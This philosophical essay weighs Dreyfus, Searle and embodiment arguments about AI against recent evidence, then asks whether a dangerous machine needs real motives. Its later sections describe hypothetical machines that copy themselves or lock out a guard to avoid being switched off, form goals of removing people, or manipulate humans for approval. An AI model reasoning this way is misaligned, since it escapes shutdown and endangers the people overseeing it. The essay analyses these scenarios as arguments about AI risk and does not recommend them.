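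These results are now old, and agents that work alone for hours are a better test. An agent asked to repair a fault in a large program faces something like the hospital robot's problem, since perhaps three of the program's thousands of files matter. It searches for a likely phrase, opens a file, runs the program, and follows the error message to the next file. METR, an American organisation that measures AI agents, estimates the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at three and a half minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025), although a later correction lowered its figures for recent models by up to a fifth. By May 2026, its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, the limit of what its tasks can reliably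 measure.

Defenders of Dreyfus can reasonably point out that these tasks come with a clear brief and a way of scoring the result, so the people who wrote them have already turned a piece of the large world into a small one. But much of the remaining work is finding out what matters, and in 1972 Dreyfus would not have expected a digital computer to do sixteen minutes of it.

So step 4 of his argument is false as a general claim, and the mistake is in step 3. A language model runs on a digital computer, and all its operations are calculation, but no one gave it a list of facts and rules about trophies and suitcases. Step 2 has held up much better. Starting in 1984, the Cyc project paid people to write down common sense as logical statements, but after millions of statements it had not produced a machine with general common sense. In 2007 Dreyfus said, "I figure I won and it's over," and he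 did have a good case against symbolic AI.

The brothers' worry about generalisation also had some merit. In 2013 researchers found that they could change a photograph of a school bus too slightly for a person to notice, yet a network that had classified the original correctly classified the altered version as an ostrich. The network had learned to sort most pictures as people do, but by using features that people don't use. Performance in ordinary cases is therefore a poor guide to performance in strange ones. No chess result or time horizon could have been evidence against Dreyfus's views on how people think or whether anything matters to a machine.

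### Relevance without care

Recent followers of Heidegger have adjusted to this record. In *The Metaphysics We Train*, Shakeri (2026), a data scientist at the University of Virginia, grants that the engineering works and that history proved Dreyfus partially wrong about it. He asks instead what the machine is doing when it performs the task. He argues that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, computes relevance without caring about it.

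The part of a transformer that computes relevance is called attention. When the model reaches the word "big" in the sentence about the trophy, it produces a list of numbers for that word, the query, and compares it with another list for each word so far, the key. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives the word a score *s*. The scores then become weights:

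$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here α<sub>i</sub> is the share of attention that word *i* receives, and the shares add up to 1. If "trophy" scores 2 and "suitcase" scores 0, and we ignore the other words, "trophy" gets 7.39/8.39, or 88%, and "suitcase" gets 12%. With "small" in place of "big", the scores might be reversed. (These scores are invented, and a real model makes many such comparisons in many layers.) The model then mixes information from the words in proportion to their shares. Training has set the numbers the model uses to compare words so that the comparisons work well.

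This is an unexpected way out of the frame problem, the problem of how a system can find what is relevant *without* checking everything. A transformer checks everything in the text it is given, which is feasible because each check takes only some multiplication, and successive layers combine the results. It still needs to be given the right text, which is why agents search.

Shakeri objects that the query demands relevance without caring about it. All significance has to be expressed as a share of a single total, which puts things people would refuse to compare on one scale. He also argues that a model can be 60% confident of one reading and 40% of another, but can't recognise that some situations call for commitment rather than a probability. He thinks models have these limits because they aren't mortal, writing that "unless a model can rot, it cannot care." In reinforcement learning, where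 a program learns from rewards, "death" is only the end of an episode, after which the program starts again.

It is harder to settle whether this predicts any failure, partly because Shakeri gives two answers. His official answer is that it doesn't. He writes that care is not a causal rival to technical explanations such as a badly chosen objective. Those explain how failures occur, while the appeal to care describes what kind of thing is prone to them. An account that leaves all the technical explanations in place gives engineers nothing new to look for.

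Shakeri makes a bolder claim about image generators, some of which have drawn trousers with three legs. He takes this as a sign that the machine has no world in which people wear trousers, and he says that more data and larger networks cannot fix it, even in principle. The paper he relies on, by Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli (2024), explains the error more simply. The networks they studied build a picture from small patches, fitting each patch to its neighbours without checking the whole. That suggests an ordinary fix, letting distant parts of the picture influence one another. Shakeri replies that even with this fix, the pictures still correlate closely with what the patch method alone would produce. But he set out to explain the third leg, and newer generators make that mistake far less often, though they still have no world in which people wear trousers.

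His best candidate for a difference in performance is a machine's failure to stop and question its task. He imagines a hospital program that is told to reduce costs and does so by denying treatment to expensive patients. A manager carrying out a similar policy may feel that something is deeply wrong even while she does it correctly, and this anxiety can make her ask whether she should be doing it at all. A machine without care feels no such anxiety. If only anxiety could prompt the question, machines would never ask it, and their performance really would differ from ours.

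Language models do raise it, however. If someone asks a current model for a triage rule that only minimises cost, it will usually warn that the rule would abandon the sickest patients. Training produced this warning, and the model presumably feels no anxiety when giving it. The warning may not appear when it is needed, and a program that only minimises a single number will never give one, so Shakeri is right that leaving such systems unsupervised is dangerous. But the danger depends on what the system has learned to respond to, and a system can respond to a threat without fear, as a chess program does when it defends its king.

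Shakeri concludes from machines' lack of care that AGI, or human-level artificial intelligence, is a category error and that the problem of aligning machines with human values is a pseudo-problem. He thinks people should treat the machine as equipment, like the carpenter's hammer, and calibrate it to serve whoever bears responsibility for it. But his own hospital case shows why this doesn't easily remove the problem. The program's builders failed to calibrate it to help the patients, and according to the misdirection premise, the same may happen with a far more able machine. Unlike a hammer, the hospital program searches for ways to save money, and its lack of care makes it no worse at finding the expensive patients.

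## What a mind without a body can know

The hospital program finds the expensive patients in records that other people typed. It has never seen a patient or felt ill. Many critics doubt that a system in this position can know what its words are about, and they conclude that intelligence has to be embodied. At least three different claims go by that name:

1. Intelligence needs sensors and limbs (the equipment claim).
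2. Intelligence needs concepts that come from a history of bodily experience (the experience claim).
3. Intelligence needs a body of its own that it has to keep going (the self-maintenance claim).

A robot vacuum cleaner has sensors and wheels, but it hasn't formed any concepts by using them. A pianist paralysed from the neck down has lost the use of her limbs but keeps a lifetime of bodily experience. An oak maintains its body but has no concepts. Jonas and Suther defend the self-maintenance claim. The equipment and experience claims are easier to test, because some people have lacked a sense or the use of their hands since birth, and some machines have now learned almost entirely from text.

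### Learning Chinese from a dictionary

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a rulebook for answering Chinese questions. He looks up the shapes on each incoming paper in the book and copies out the reply. People outside think someone in the room speaks Chinese, but Searle doesn't understand a word.

Searle thinks that connecting the room to cameras and microphones would supply "just more Chinese", as *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) puts it. The camera's signal would reach him as another string of symbols, and he couldn't tell that it came from a camera. If he is right, the equipment claim is irrelevant, because no amount of equipment would help. But the brain is in a similar position. The optic nerve delivers electrical pulses, and no single nerve cell understands that they came from an eye. Searle thinks the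 brain has biological powers that turn such signals into understanding. That may be so, but then the machine would fail to understand because it isn't a brain, rather than because it lacks a body.

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad narrowed Searle's puzzle to the question of how symbols can be about things for the system that uses them, and not only for the people who read its output. He called this the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains it with his example of a learner who knows no language and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. The learner looks up a word, finds a definition made of other unknown words, and looks those up in turn, without ever connecting any of the words to a real thing such as a horse or a river.

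Unlike Searle, Harnad thought the problem was solvable. Someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn from a description that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then recognise the first zebra they meet. So a system needs direct contact with the things some of its words refer to, and it can learn the rest through language. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2016), by Harnad and colleagues, treated a dictionary as a network in which each word is linked to the words that define it, and found that about 1% of the words were enough to define all the others. Knowing a word takes more than knowing its definition, but the figure suggests that only a small part of a vocabulary may have to be learned through the body.

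### What text carries

A language model trained only on text seems to lack even that 1%. But it learns from much more than a dictionary contains, because its training text includes billions of sentences in which people talk about a world they share. For example, people write that the train from Paris to Lyon takes about two hours, that Lyon to Marseille takes a little less, and that Paris to Marseille takes just over three. A reader who had never seen a map could work out that Lyon is roughly on the way to Marseille, and with enough such remarks could draw most of the map.

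Language models do something like this. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark recorded the internal activity of Llama 2, a text-only model from Meta, as it processed place names. They could estimate each place's latitude and longitude from a simple weighted sum of that activity. But a model might contain such information without using it. Kenneth Li and colleagues addressed this possibility in *Emergent World Representations* (2023). They trained a small network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it any description of the board. They could read the position of the discs from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to flip a disc, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

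Text alone can't convey some things, such as which direction is left and which is right. A map drawn only from distances might be a mirror image of the real one, and adding more distances wouldn't reveal the mistake. Similarly, a reader who had only ever had descriptions could learn that English runs from left to right and that the heart is slightly to the left, and answer every question about such facts correctly, while having the two directions swapped. Kant noticed in 1768 that a left and a right hand can agree in all their internal measurements and still not fit the same glove.

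This gap does no harm to a system that only answers in words, since all its answers are correct. It would matter if the system had to move a robot's arm to the left, but one demonstration would correct it. The example therefore fits Harnad's view better than Searle's. Text gives a system most of the structure of the world, and contact with the world is needed to tie that structure to real things in a few places.

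### Getting around the problem

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, accept that text mirrors the world but deny that this grounds a model's words. They argue that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it. People connected words to things by seeing snow, grasping cups, and answering to one another for what they said, then wrote the results down. A model finds patterns in the writing. On this view, it learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France" without learning that this is so.

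They also give a formal test of when the shortcut works. If *h* is a person's situation, including their question and what they already know, then a model's answer is sound when

$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

Here *P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) is the set of claims that a reader would take from the model's answer, and *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*) is the set that an ideally careful person would draw from reliable texts. The symbol ⊆ means that every claim in the first set is also in the second. When Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a refund rule that the airline didn't have, its answer was a hallucination because it contained a claim outside the second set.

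In another of their cases, the payment company Klarna's support chatbot correctly answered a question about programming in Python. The test counts this as a failure because nothing in Klarna's documents supported the answer. So the test measures whether an answer follows from a chosen body of texts, which has little to do with whether the words are grounded. Floridi and colleagues also claim that hallucinations are inevitable because models lack grounding. But a pocket calculator has no grounding and doesn't invent sums, while an airline clerk with plenty of experience of aeroplanes can still invent a refund rule.

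Their main argument depends on whether a model's connection to Paris is different in kind from a person's, and it doesn't need the formula. Most people who know about Paris have never lived there, and nobody alive has met Julius Caesar. Floridi and colleagues allow that testimony can connect a person to a distant thing through those who saw it. The same sort of chain leads from Paris to the people who described it, to their descriptions, and then to a model's weights. The best answer for their side is that a person who reads about Paris already knows from experience what a street and a river are, while a model trained only on text has no experience to draw on.

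That answer is reasonable for text-only models, but it would seem not to rule out a model that also learned from cameras or from moving a robot around a room. Floridi and colleagues rule out such a model too, because they hold that an image file is one more representation, and that even a robot processes sensor data where a person has experience. This repeats Searle's "more Chinese" reply. Their argument has become a claim about the robot's nature, because they no longer name anything it would fail to do.

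Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a different conclusion because they ask a narrower question. They distinguish five meanings of "grounding" and argue that only one, reference, is central to Harnad's problem. On the theories they use, something inside a system refers to a feature of the world if it carries information about that feature and the system's history has given it the function of doing so. The nerve cells a frog uses to catch flies have this function because they helped the frog's ancestors feed. Training can create a similar history. When people rate a model's answers for accuracy, training strengthens whatever in the model tracks facts about the world, not just which words usually come next.

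By this standard, a body is neither necessary nor sufficient. A text-only model could pass, while a model trained to match pictures with captions could fail, because its training might only require matching one kind of data to another. Human ratings are weak support for the argument, since raters often reward what sounds right. Automatic checks are better support, because whether a program runs doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that they aren't claiming that models understand anything.

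Some critics draw practical consequences from the lack of grounding. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, lists grounding as one of twenty-three constraints on general intelligence, and remarks that an agent whose symbols aren't connected to the shared world can't be a witness. A text-only model can't testify about yesterday's collision at the crossroads, but neither can a person who was at home at the time. Both know what a collision is supposed to be, but lack information about this one, which a camera at the crossroads could supply.

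### Madeleine

A patient whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks called Madeleine J. came up repeatedly in arguments about bodies and concepts. According to *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985), Sacks met her in 1980, when she was about sixty. She had been blind from birth and had cerebral palsy, and her family had always looked after her. He found her eloquent and exceptionally well read. She had never learned Braille, because she thought her hands were useless, and had instead listened to recordings or to other people reading aloud.

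Doug Lenat, who founded the Cyc project, used Madeleine's case against Dreyfus. He argued that if she could become fluent and intelligent mostly by being talked to, a computer with no human body could too. Dreyfus replied in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992) that Madeleine wasn't disembodied. She had feelings, and her body had an inside and an outside and could be moved around in the world. He thought this was enough for her to empathise with other people and share something of how they dealt with things.

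Both of them had a point. Madeleine's case is evidence against the view that a person has to handle things to talk about them intelligently. But she could hear, taste, be hungry and be lifted out of bed, so it doesn't show what someone could learn from language alone.

The sociologist Harry Collins sided with Lenat, with a qualification. He thinks people have confused the body of an individual with the bodies of a community. People wouldn't talk about tennis if nobody played it, and a society of creatures whose legs didn't bend would probably have no word for chairs. But once a language exists, someone can learn it from its speakers without being able to do what they do, so an individual member of a society may need very little body.

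Collins calls this kind of fluency interactional expertise, and he tested his own. He had spent years among gravitational-wave physicists without ever doing their work. In 2006 *Nature* reported a test in which he and one of the physicists answered the same technical questions in writing. Of the nine specialists who judged the answers, seven couldn't tell which were Collins's, and the other two thought he was the physicist.

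In *The trouble with Madeleine* (2004), Collins answers critics who accused him of treating the body as a collection of parts that can be subtracted one at a time. He later made a more important concession, that Madeleine's case helps Lenat less than he had thought. Cats and dogs grow up in human families, often with as much attention as a baby gets, and never learn to talk. Madeleine could learn because she had a human brain, and human brains evolved in creatures that used their hands and voices together. A computer doesn't start with such a brain, and Collins concluded that whether anyone can build a suitable one without evolving it in a body is a question for AI research.

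Language models have since provided much of the answer. They hold fluent written conversations about tennis, chairs and gravitational waves without a human brain or the evolutionary history behind one. Collins's distinction helps explain how. The people who wrote the models' training text had bodies, and their language reflected this, so the models didn't have to work out for themselves what bodies are like.

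Sacks asked Madeleine's nurses to leave her food slightly out of reach now and then, and one day she impatiently reached out and grabbed a bagel. After that she wanted to touch everything. At first she had to infer what she was holding, identifying a fork as something long and flat with several sharp prongs. Soon she recognised things at once, and within a year she was modelling heads in clay. If this is accurate, sixty years of listening had given her the knowledge to identify a fork by reasoning, but not the ability to recognise one by touch or to make anything.

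The accuracy of Sacks's account of Madeleine is less certain than it used to be. Nautilus reports that the journalist Rachel Aviv, in an investigation for *The New Yorker*, found unpublished journals suggesting that Sacks invented parts of his patients' stories. One of those patients, whom he called Rebecca, appears in the same book as Madeleine. A philosophical argument shouldn't depend on a single case history anyway, and there is now experimental evidence about people who have never seen.

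### What blind adults know about animals

Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared what blind and sighted people know about how animals look in *Knowledge of Animal Appearance Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2019). They studied 20 adults who had been blind from birth and two groups of sighted adults, one of 20 and one of 35. The participants ranked animals by size and height, and sorted them separately by shape, skin texture and colour. They also picked the odd one out of three by shape, and chose which texture an animal had.

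The blind and sighted groups agreed substantially, though not perfectly, about everything except colour. This would be surprising if blind people learned what animals look like by remembering what sighted people tell them, because colour is the easiest of these features to put into words. Sighted people agreed most closely about colour when Kim, Elli and Bedny asked them to describe the animals. Almost everyone has heard that elephants are grey, but the blind participants hadn't memorised a list of such facts.

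The blind participants' mistakes suggest that they instead inferred an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is and where it lives. For example, they tended to give bats the texture of mammals and the shape of birds. Inference works well for texture, since nearly all birds have feathers, but badly for colour, since similar animals such as polar bears and black bears can have different colours. *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults*, a 2021 follow-up by Kim and other colleagues, found that blind people understood how colour works even when they didn't know the colours of particular things. Like sighted people, they expected two bananas to match in colour more often than two cars.

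So the experience claim is too strong if it means that nobody can know how things look without having seen them. In a 2019 reply to the experiment, Molly Lewis, Martin Zettersten and Gary Lupyan showed that the statistics of word use contain a good deal of information about how animals look. Neither result shows that language is enough without any senses. Every blind participant had stroked a cat or a dog, or at least knew what fur feels like, and could use that knowledge to understand what people said about lions.

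### Flowers and hammers

Language models are a more radical test, because a text-only model has no senses at all. Qihui Xu and colleagues compared such models with people in *Large Language Models Without Grounding Recover Non-Sensorimotor but Not Sensorimotor Features of Human Concepts* (2025). They used 4,442 words that people had already rated in two surveys. In one, 829 people rated words for features such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete their meaning is. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience each thing through each of six senses, including the sense of what is happening inside the body, and with each of five parts of the body, such as the hand or the mouth. Xu and colleagues put the same questions to two models from OpenAI, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and two from Google, PaLM and Gemini.

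The models' ratings were most like human ratings for features that have little to do with the senses, such as pleasantness, less alike for sensory features, and least alike for movement. A model could rate flowers as pleasant, as people do, but be less reliable about how much people experience them by smell or handle them. GPT-4 and Gemini, which were also trained on images, matched human ratings more closely than the text-only models did, especially on features related to vision. Other differences between the models might explain the closer match, but a general improvement would not obviously have favoured vision.

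This is the best evidence here for the experience claim. The models did progressively worse from pleasantness to smell to movement, which is roughly what one would expect if bodily experience gives people something they rarely write down. Few writers mention using their thumb to open a jar, for example, because readers already know this from their own experience.

However, the experiment tests whether a model reports human experience as humans do, not whether it can reason correctly about jars. A model might misjudge how much people feel they use their torso in rowing and still design a good boat. All four models also date from 2022 and 2023, and their makers have long since replaced them.

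Work on models that learn from images has given mixed results. Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024), whom Floridi and colleagues cite, found that these models respond to some visual features of what a sentence describes, but differ from people on what can be done with an object and how it is oriented. Wu and colleagues (2025), whom they also discuss, trained models on data that kept scenes separate from the words about them. The models learned to give a word a higher probability when the matching thing was in the scene, beyond what the words alone would predict. This effect depended on components in the middle layers that collect information from the scene, and the models did worse when the researchers disabled some of them. By most ordinary standards this is a connection between words and what they are about, even if the scene reaches the model as numbers.

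### Robots

The equipment claim is easier to assess with a model that controls a robot. Engineers usually start with a model that has learned from text and images on the web, then train it on recordings of people steering robots by remote control. The trained model takes in camera pictures and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", and produces movements of the robot's arm and gripper.

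On LIBERO, a popular set of simulated table-top tasks, the best of these models had reached success rates of about 95% by 2025. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), Senyu Fei and colleagues found that modest changes to the position of the camera or the robot's starting pose reduced success from 95% to below 30%. Changing the wording of the instructions made little difference because the models mostly ignored the instructions. They had learned the movements that worked in familiar scenes but hadn't connected the words to the objects in the way a user would assume.

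Longer tasks were harder still. The BEHAVIOR challenge, run by researchers at Stanford University in 2025, set 50 household jobs in a detailed simulation, such as tidying a room or preparing food. The winning entry scored 26%, including credit for partly completed jobs. Models that see without acting also had odd weaknesses. *BabyVision*, a benchmark published in January 2026, consists of visual puzzles that need hardly any language. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.7% on it, compared with 94.1% for adults. These results are from nine months to more than a year old, a long time in this field, and newer models may well do better. Company videos of robots folding laundry don't help much in judging progress, because they don't show how often the robots failed.

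Even so, programs were much better at work on a screen. When one program was managing about a quarter of a set of simulated chores, others were doing programming tasks that would take a skilled person several hours. The roboticist Hans Moravec had described this pattern in 1988, when he observed that it was fairly easy to get computers to match adults on intelligence tests but very hard to get them to match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving.

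Embodiment theorists can count the pattern as support for their view, since skill at language evidently doesn't bring skill with a body. But a lack of practice could also explain it. The BEHAVIOR organisers provided about 1,200 hours of recorded demonstrations. A child who is awake for twelve hours a day has had nearly 9,000 hours with her own body by her second birthday, and she chose many of the movements herself. If practice is the problem, more robots and better simulations should narrow the gap. The embodiment theorists will have a much stronger case if robots stay clumsy after comparable practice.

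It also matters which skills the ability premise requires. It is now very hard to maintain that a system needs a bodily history to be good at mathematics or programming. A more careful view, that a machine needs practice with a body to become good at using one, is probably true. But this would limit a superintelligence only as far as its plans required it to act physically itself, and a machine that could write, persuade and pay could get people to do many things for it.

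### Who is speaking

Embodiment may also give meaning to the words people use about minds. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) asks how far such words can apply to disembodied AI systems. He calls a chatbot disembodied because it has no single body through which it deals, in continuous time, with a lasting world that it shares with others, although it does run on physical computers in data centres. He considers only systems like the chatbots of early 2024, without tools, images or memories of earlier conversations.

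It is already hard to say how time would seem to a mind without a body. A cook can't pause halfway through boiling milk, because the milk keeps heating. A language model produces its reply one fragment at a time, and the computer could stop for a week between two fragments without changing the reply. Shanahan resists the inference that any experiences such a system had would be a series of isolated flashes, which the psychologist William James compared to the spark of a glow-worm. His reason is that each step takes account of the conversation so far and is directed at what comes next. He also resists the opposite conclusion, that the experiences would be continuous. There may be no fact about how time seems to such a system that further research would reveal.

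It is just as hard to say what the system refers to when it produces the word "I". For a person, the living body normally settles the matter. For a chatbot there are several candidates:

- the trained model, which is a mathematical object;
- the program that is running it for thousands of users at once;
- the part of that program that is serving one user;
- a single conversation, which can lie dormant for months and then continue.

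A chatbot's "I" doesn't always refer to the same thing. If it writes "our interaction will help me to improve", "me" can't be the present conversation, because any improvement will come in a later version. If it denies having said something that it wrote to the same user in another window, "I" has to mean only this conversation for the denial to be true. Shanahan draws a comparison with the film *Her* (2013), in which a man learns that the AI he loves is talking to 8,316 other people and is in love with hundreds of them. That AI knows about its other conversations, whereas the copies of a real chatbot have no information about one another. Anyone with the transcript can also edit a conversation, duplicate it or splice it into a different one.

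Shanahan concludes that we won't find anything hidden in the machine that shows which candidate is the real self, and that people will have to agree on ways of talking that suit such systems. He thinks the exercise should also make us less confident that humans have a fixed self, which Buddhist philosophers have long denied.

The agents of 2026 fit the description less well than the chatbots he had in mind. An agent trying to book the last seat on a train can't pause for a week any more than the cook can. Many agents keep notes from one task to the next, which gives them something like a past. But people can still copy an agent, restore it from an earlier state, or run a hundred copies side by side, so it is still unclear which one is the agent.

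The shared-means premise uses a word of this kind when it says that a machine with a goal has reason to survive. An animal's body determines what counts as surviving, but nothing does so for a system that people can copy and restart. The premise can still make sense for such a system because Bostrom's argument starts from the goal. A machine that was trying to bring something about could treat any copy or successor that would carry on the work as good enough. It wouldn't need to know who "I" is, and switching off one copy might not stop the others.

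## Whether a dangerous machine needs real motives

A machine that accepted any copy as a replacement for itself, provided the work went on, would seem to want the work done. Searle denied that a computer can want anything. In October 2014 he reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for The New York Review of Books, and argued from this denial that people needn't fear the machines Bostrom describes. He didn't number his steps, but they come to this:

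1. A superintelligence that set out to destroy us would need real motives for doing so.
2. Only a conscious being has real motives.
3. Computers aren't conscious.
4. So there is no real danger of superintelligent computers "rising up and killing us, all by themselves".

Searle's conclusion covers only machines acting "all by themselves", and he found it easy to imagine a person programming robots to kill every human they recognised. Levine, in the sympathetic summary *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, takes him to mean that computers endanger us only when people misuse them, as people can misuse fire or nuclear reactions. Searle also accepted that for many purposes behaviour is all we need from a machine, and asked who cares whether a computer that flies a plane is conscious. He made an exception for malice because he thought a malicious motive has to be real.

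### Why a computer would have no motives

Premise 3 comes from the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which Searle imagines answering Chinese questions from a rulebook without understanding them. Searle concludes in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990) that a program only manipulates symbols, whereas a brain attaches meaning to them.

The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. But anyone who asked him in Chinese whether he understood the language would presumably hear "yes", and it's unclear why a "no" in English should settle the matter.

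The 2014 review adds an argument about computation itself. As Ned O'Gorman explains in The Hedgehog Review (2014), Searle distinguishes things that exist whatever we think, such as mountains, from things that depend on our attitudes, such as money. He puts a machine's computation in the second group. Five beads on an abacus wire are just beads until someone reads them as a number. If he is right, computation can't produce a mind, because it only counts as computation if a mind already exists to interpret it.

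Both arguments are about programs, and Searle didn't extend them to every possible machine. In 1990 he called human beings machines of a special biological kind, and allowed that people might one day make a thinking machine from silicon chips or vacuum tubes. Such a machine would have to duplicate what the brain does, the way an artificial heart pumps blood and a computer model of a heart doesn't. So his reassurance doesn't cover a machine that duplicated the brain's powers, which could have real motives, possibly bad ones.

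A woman who is asleep still wants the promotion she has applied for, so premise 2 seems too strong. Searle answered in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that an unconscious desire counts as a desire because the person could become conscious of it. On his view a computer couldn't become conscious of a desire, so it doesn't have desires even in the way a sleeper does.

Most of Searle's critics leave these two premises alone and attack premise 1.

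### Desires with a prefix

In *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström grants the Chinese room for the sake of argument, though he doesn't find it convincing. He starts from Searle's admission that a program running on a silicon chip might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain.

Suppose engineers copy a woman's brain in this way, and she comes to believe that Manchester United will win the Premier League. The copy will say the same things about football as she does, so something in it has to correspond to her belief. Häggström calls this a z-belief, with the z short for "zombie", philosophers' name for a being that behaves like a person but has no experiences. If the woman can come to want humanity wiped out, her copy can come to z-want it. Searle has to accept this conclusion or take back his admission.

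Häggström also has an example that doesn't require copying a brain. A chess program scores each position it might reach. Its programmers don't fix every detail of the scoring, because the program adjusts it by playing many fast games against versions of itself. Suppose it learns to give a high score to positions in which the pawns have a certain structure and both its rooks stand on the c-file, the third column of the board. The program will then tend to move both rooks there, though nobody told it to. It has formed a z-desire to put them there. The opponent faces the same position whether this is a desire or only a z-desire.

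In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips works out that people will try to stop it, so it forms the further goal of getting rid of them. Searle would have to say that the machine only z-understands this and only z-wants people gone. Häggström asks why it couldn't form that z-desire unsupervised if chess programs already form z-desires about rooks.

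One might object that too many things have z-desires. A thermostat z-desires a warm room, and perhaps a river z-desires the sea. William James addressed a similar worry in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) by comparing iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. If a card covers the magnet, the filings just press against it, but if a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it. James took this flexibility as a sign of a mind. Searle would disagree, but flexibility is still a good test of which z-desires are worth worrying about. A chess program whose route to the c-file is blocked searches for another, whereas a thermostat with a broken boiler keeps signalling for heat.

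Häggström's reply refutes premise 1 if "real motives" means motives that somebody feels, but it doesn't show that the paperclip machine is possible. The chess program chooses among legal moves that people defined in advance, while a machine that z-wanted people out of the way would have to find out for itself what it could do. The brain copy could do that, but only because the example assumes a machine with all of a person's abilities. The ability premise therefore needs a separate argument.

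### Good decisions under a bad objective

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist whose machines had no internal maps, also tried to calm fears about AI in 2014. He thought AI would remain a tool because nobody would soon know how to build a machine human enough to be malevolent. Like Searle, he seems to have assumed that only a malevolent machine could be dangerous.

Russell's reply, which MIRI quotes, is that the main concern isn't "spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions. He measures the quality of a decision by its expected utility:

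$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Here *a* is an action, *o* is a possible outcome, *P*(*o* | *a*) is the probability of *o* if the machine takes *a*, and *U*(*o*) is the score the machine's objective gives *o*. The best decision is the action with the highest total. People try to write the objective, but it may not match what they care about.

Russell adds that a capable enough machine will prefer to stay in existence and acquire resources for the sake of its task. An invented example shows how this preference can follow from the formula. A machine has to finish a stock count by morning, and its objective scores 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. If it just does the count, there is a 10% chance that a guard will switch it off for the night, so the expected score is 0.9. If it first copies itself to a second computer, the guard no longer matters, but there is a 3% chance that the delay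 will make it miss the deadline. The expected score is then 0.97, so the machine makes the copy. Its builders could deduct 0.2 for any unauthorised copy, which would lower the score for this plan to 0.77. But if locking the guard out scores 0.95, the machine will do that instead, unless the builders have penalised that too.

The calculation doesn't include a wish to live, but it does assume that the machine really ranks its actions by such a score. A language model contains no explicit ranking of this kind, and how closely its behaviour resembles that of a machine with one is an empirical question.

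Bostrom says his argument doesn't depend on consciousness. According to MIRI, his book calls its definition of superintelligence "noncommittal regarding qualia" (how experiences feel to whoever has them). In a footnote he adds that a superintelligent machine could have true intentionality, meaning thoughts that are really about something, but that this seems irrelevant to the book's concerns. Searle's review doesn't mention this footnote, although it names him.

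The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, accuses Searle of having things backwards. Searle had written that inner mental processes are what matters and that, if those are wrong, the resulting behaviour is irrelevant. This is reasonable as a claim about building an artificial brain, which Searle was discussing, but Hibbard points out that it is a poor guide to safety because the danger lies in what the machine does. One of his examples is a machine that is rewarded for human approval and finds that the easiest way to get more is to change the humans, which it could do without bearing anyone ill will.

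MIRI makes a similar point with invasive species, which can drive their competitors to extinction without hating them. Searle's argument does support the modest conclusion that if computers aren't conscious, none of them will ever kill us out of malice.

### Papers that do rely on awareness

Searle misjudged Bostrom, but other writers do make consciousness part of the danger. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, selected from a database search in September 2024. It reports that a "considerable proportion" of them connect loss of control with mental states such as consciousness, awareness or sentience, but it doesn't give a number. In one of the papers, Harvey expects AI to develop motivations as it becomes aware of its own mortality. In another, Saavedra-Rivano dates the long-term impact of AI from the moment machines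 become self-conscious.

Searle's argument works against Harvey's version, because if no computer is ever aware of anything, none will acquire motives by becoming aware that it can die. Bareis and colleagues add that such papers tend to treat machine consciousness as a matter of time and rarely explain how better performance would bring it about.

However, the proportion that depends on awareness may be smaller than their list of examples suggests. They cite several of the same papers for defining AI by what it can do, including work by the philosopher Leonard Dung, who asks for superiority in strategically important areas such as planning, persuasion and hacking. Dung has also written about the risk that AI systems might suffer, but that is a worry about harm to machines, not a premise about how they escape control. The list of mental states also includes autonomy, which can mean just working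 without supervision. The review covers only articles, so it doesn't include Bostrom's book.

Authors who rely on awareness can often repair their arguments. For example, Harvey's machine doesn't have to dread death if it can predict that being switched off would leave its task unfinished.

### Alive, embodied or caring

Critics can replace "conscious" in Searle's second and third premises with other words. "Alive" gives a version based on Suther's claim that only living things have purposes of their own, while "embodied" and "caring" give versions that someone influenced by Dreyfus or Heidegger might prefer. If the claim is only about the machine's nature, Häggström's reply works just as well against all of them, because a chess program can double its rooks without a metabolism, a body to look after or a stake in the game.

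MIRI's comparison with invasive species is less useful here, because every invasive species is alive. A better example is the program that Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released onto the internet in 1988. It copied itself from one computer to the next, and he apparently meant it to go unnoticed. But it kept reinfecting the same computers, and thousands of them slowed down until they were useless. The program had no purposes of its own in Suther's sense, yet its author had lost control of it within hours.

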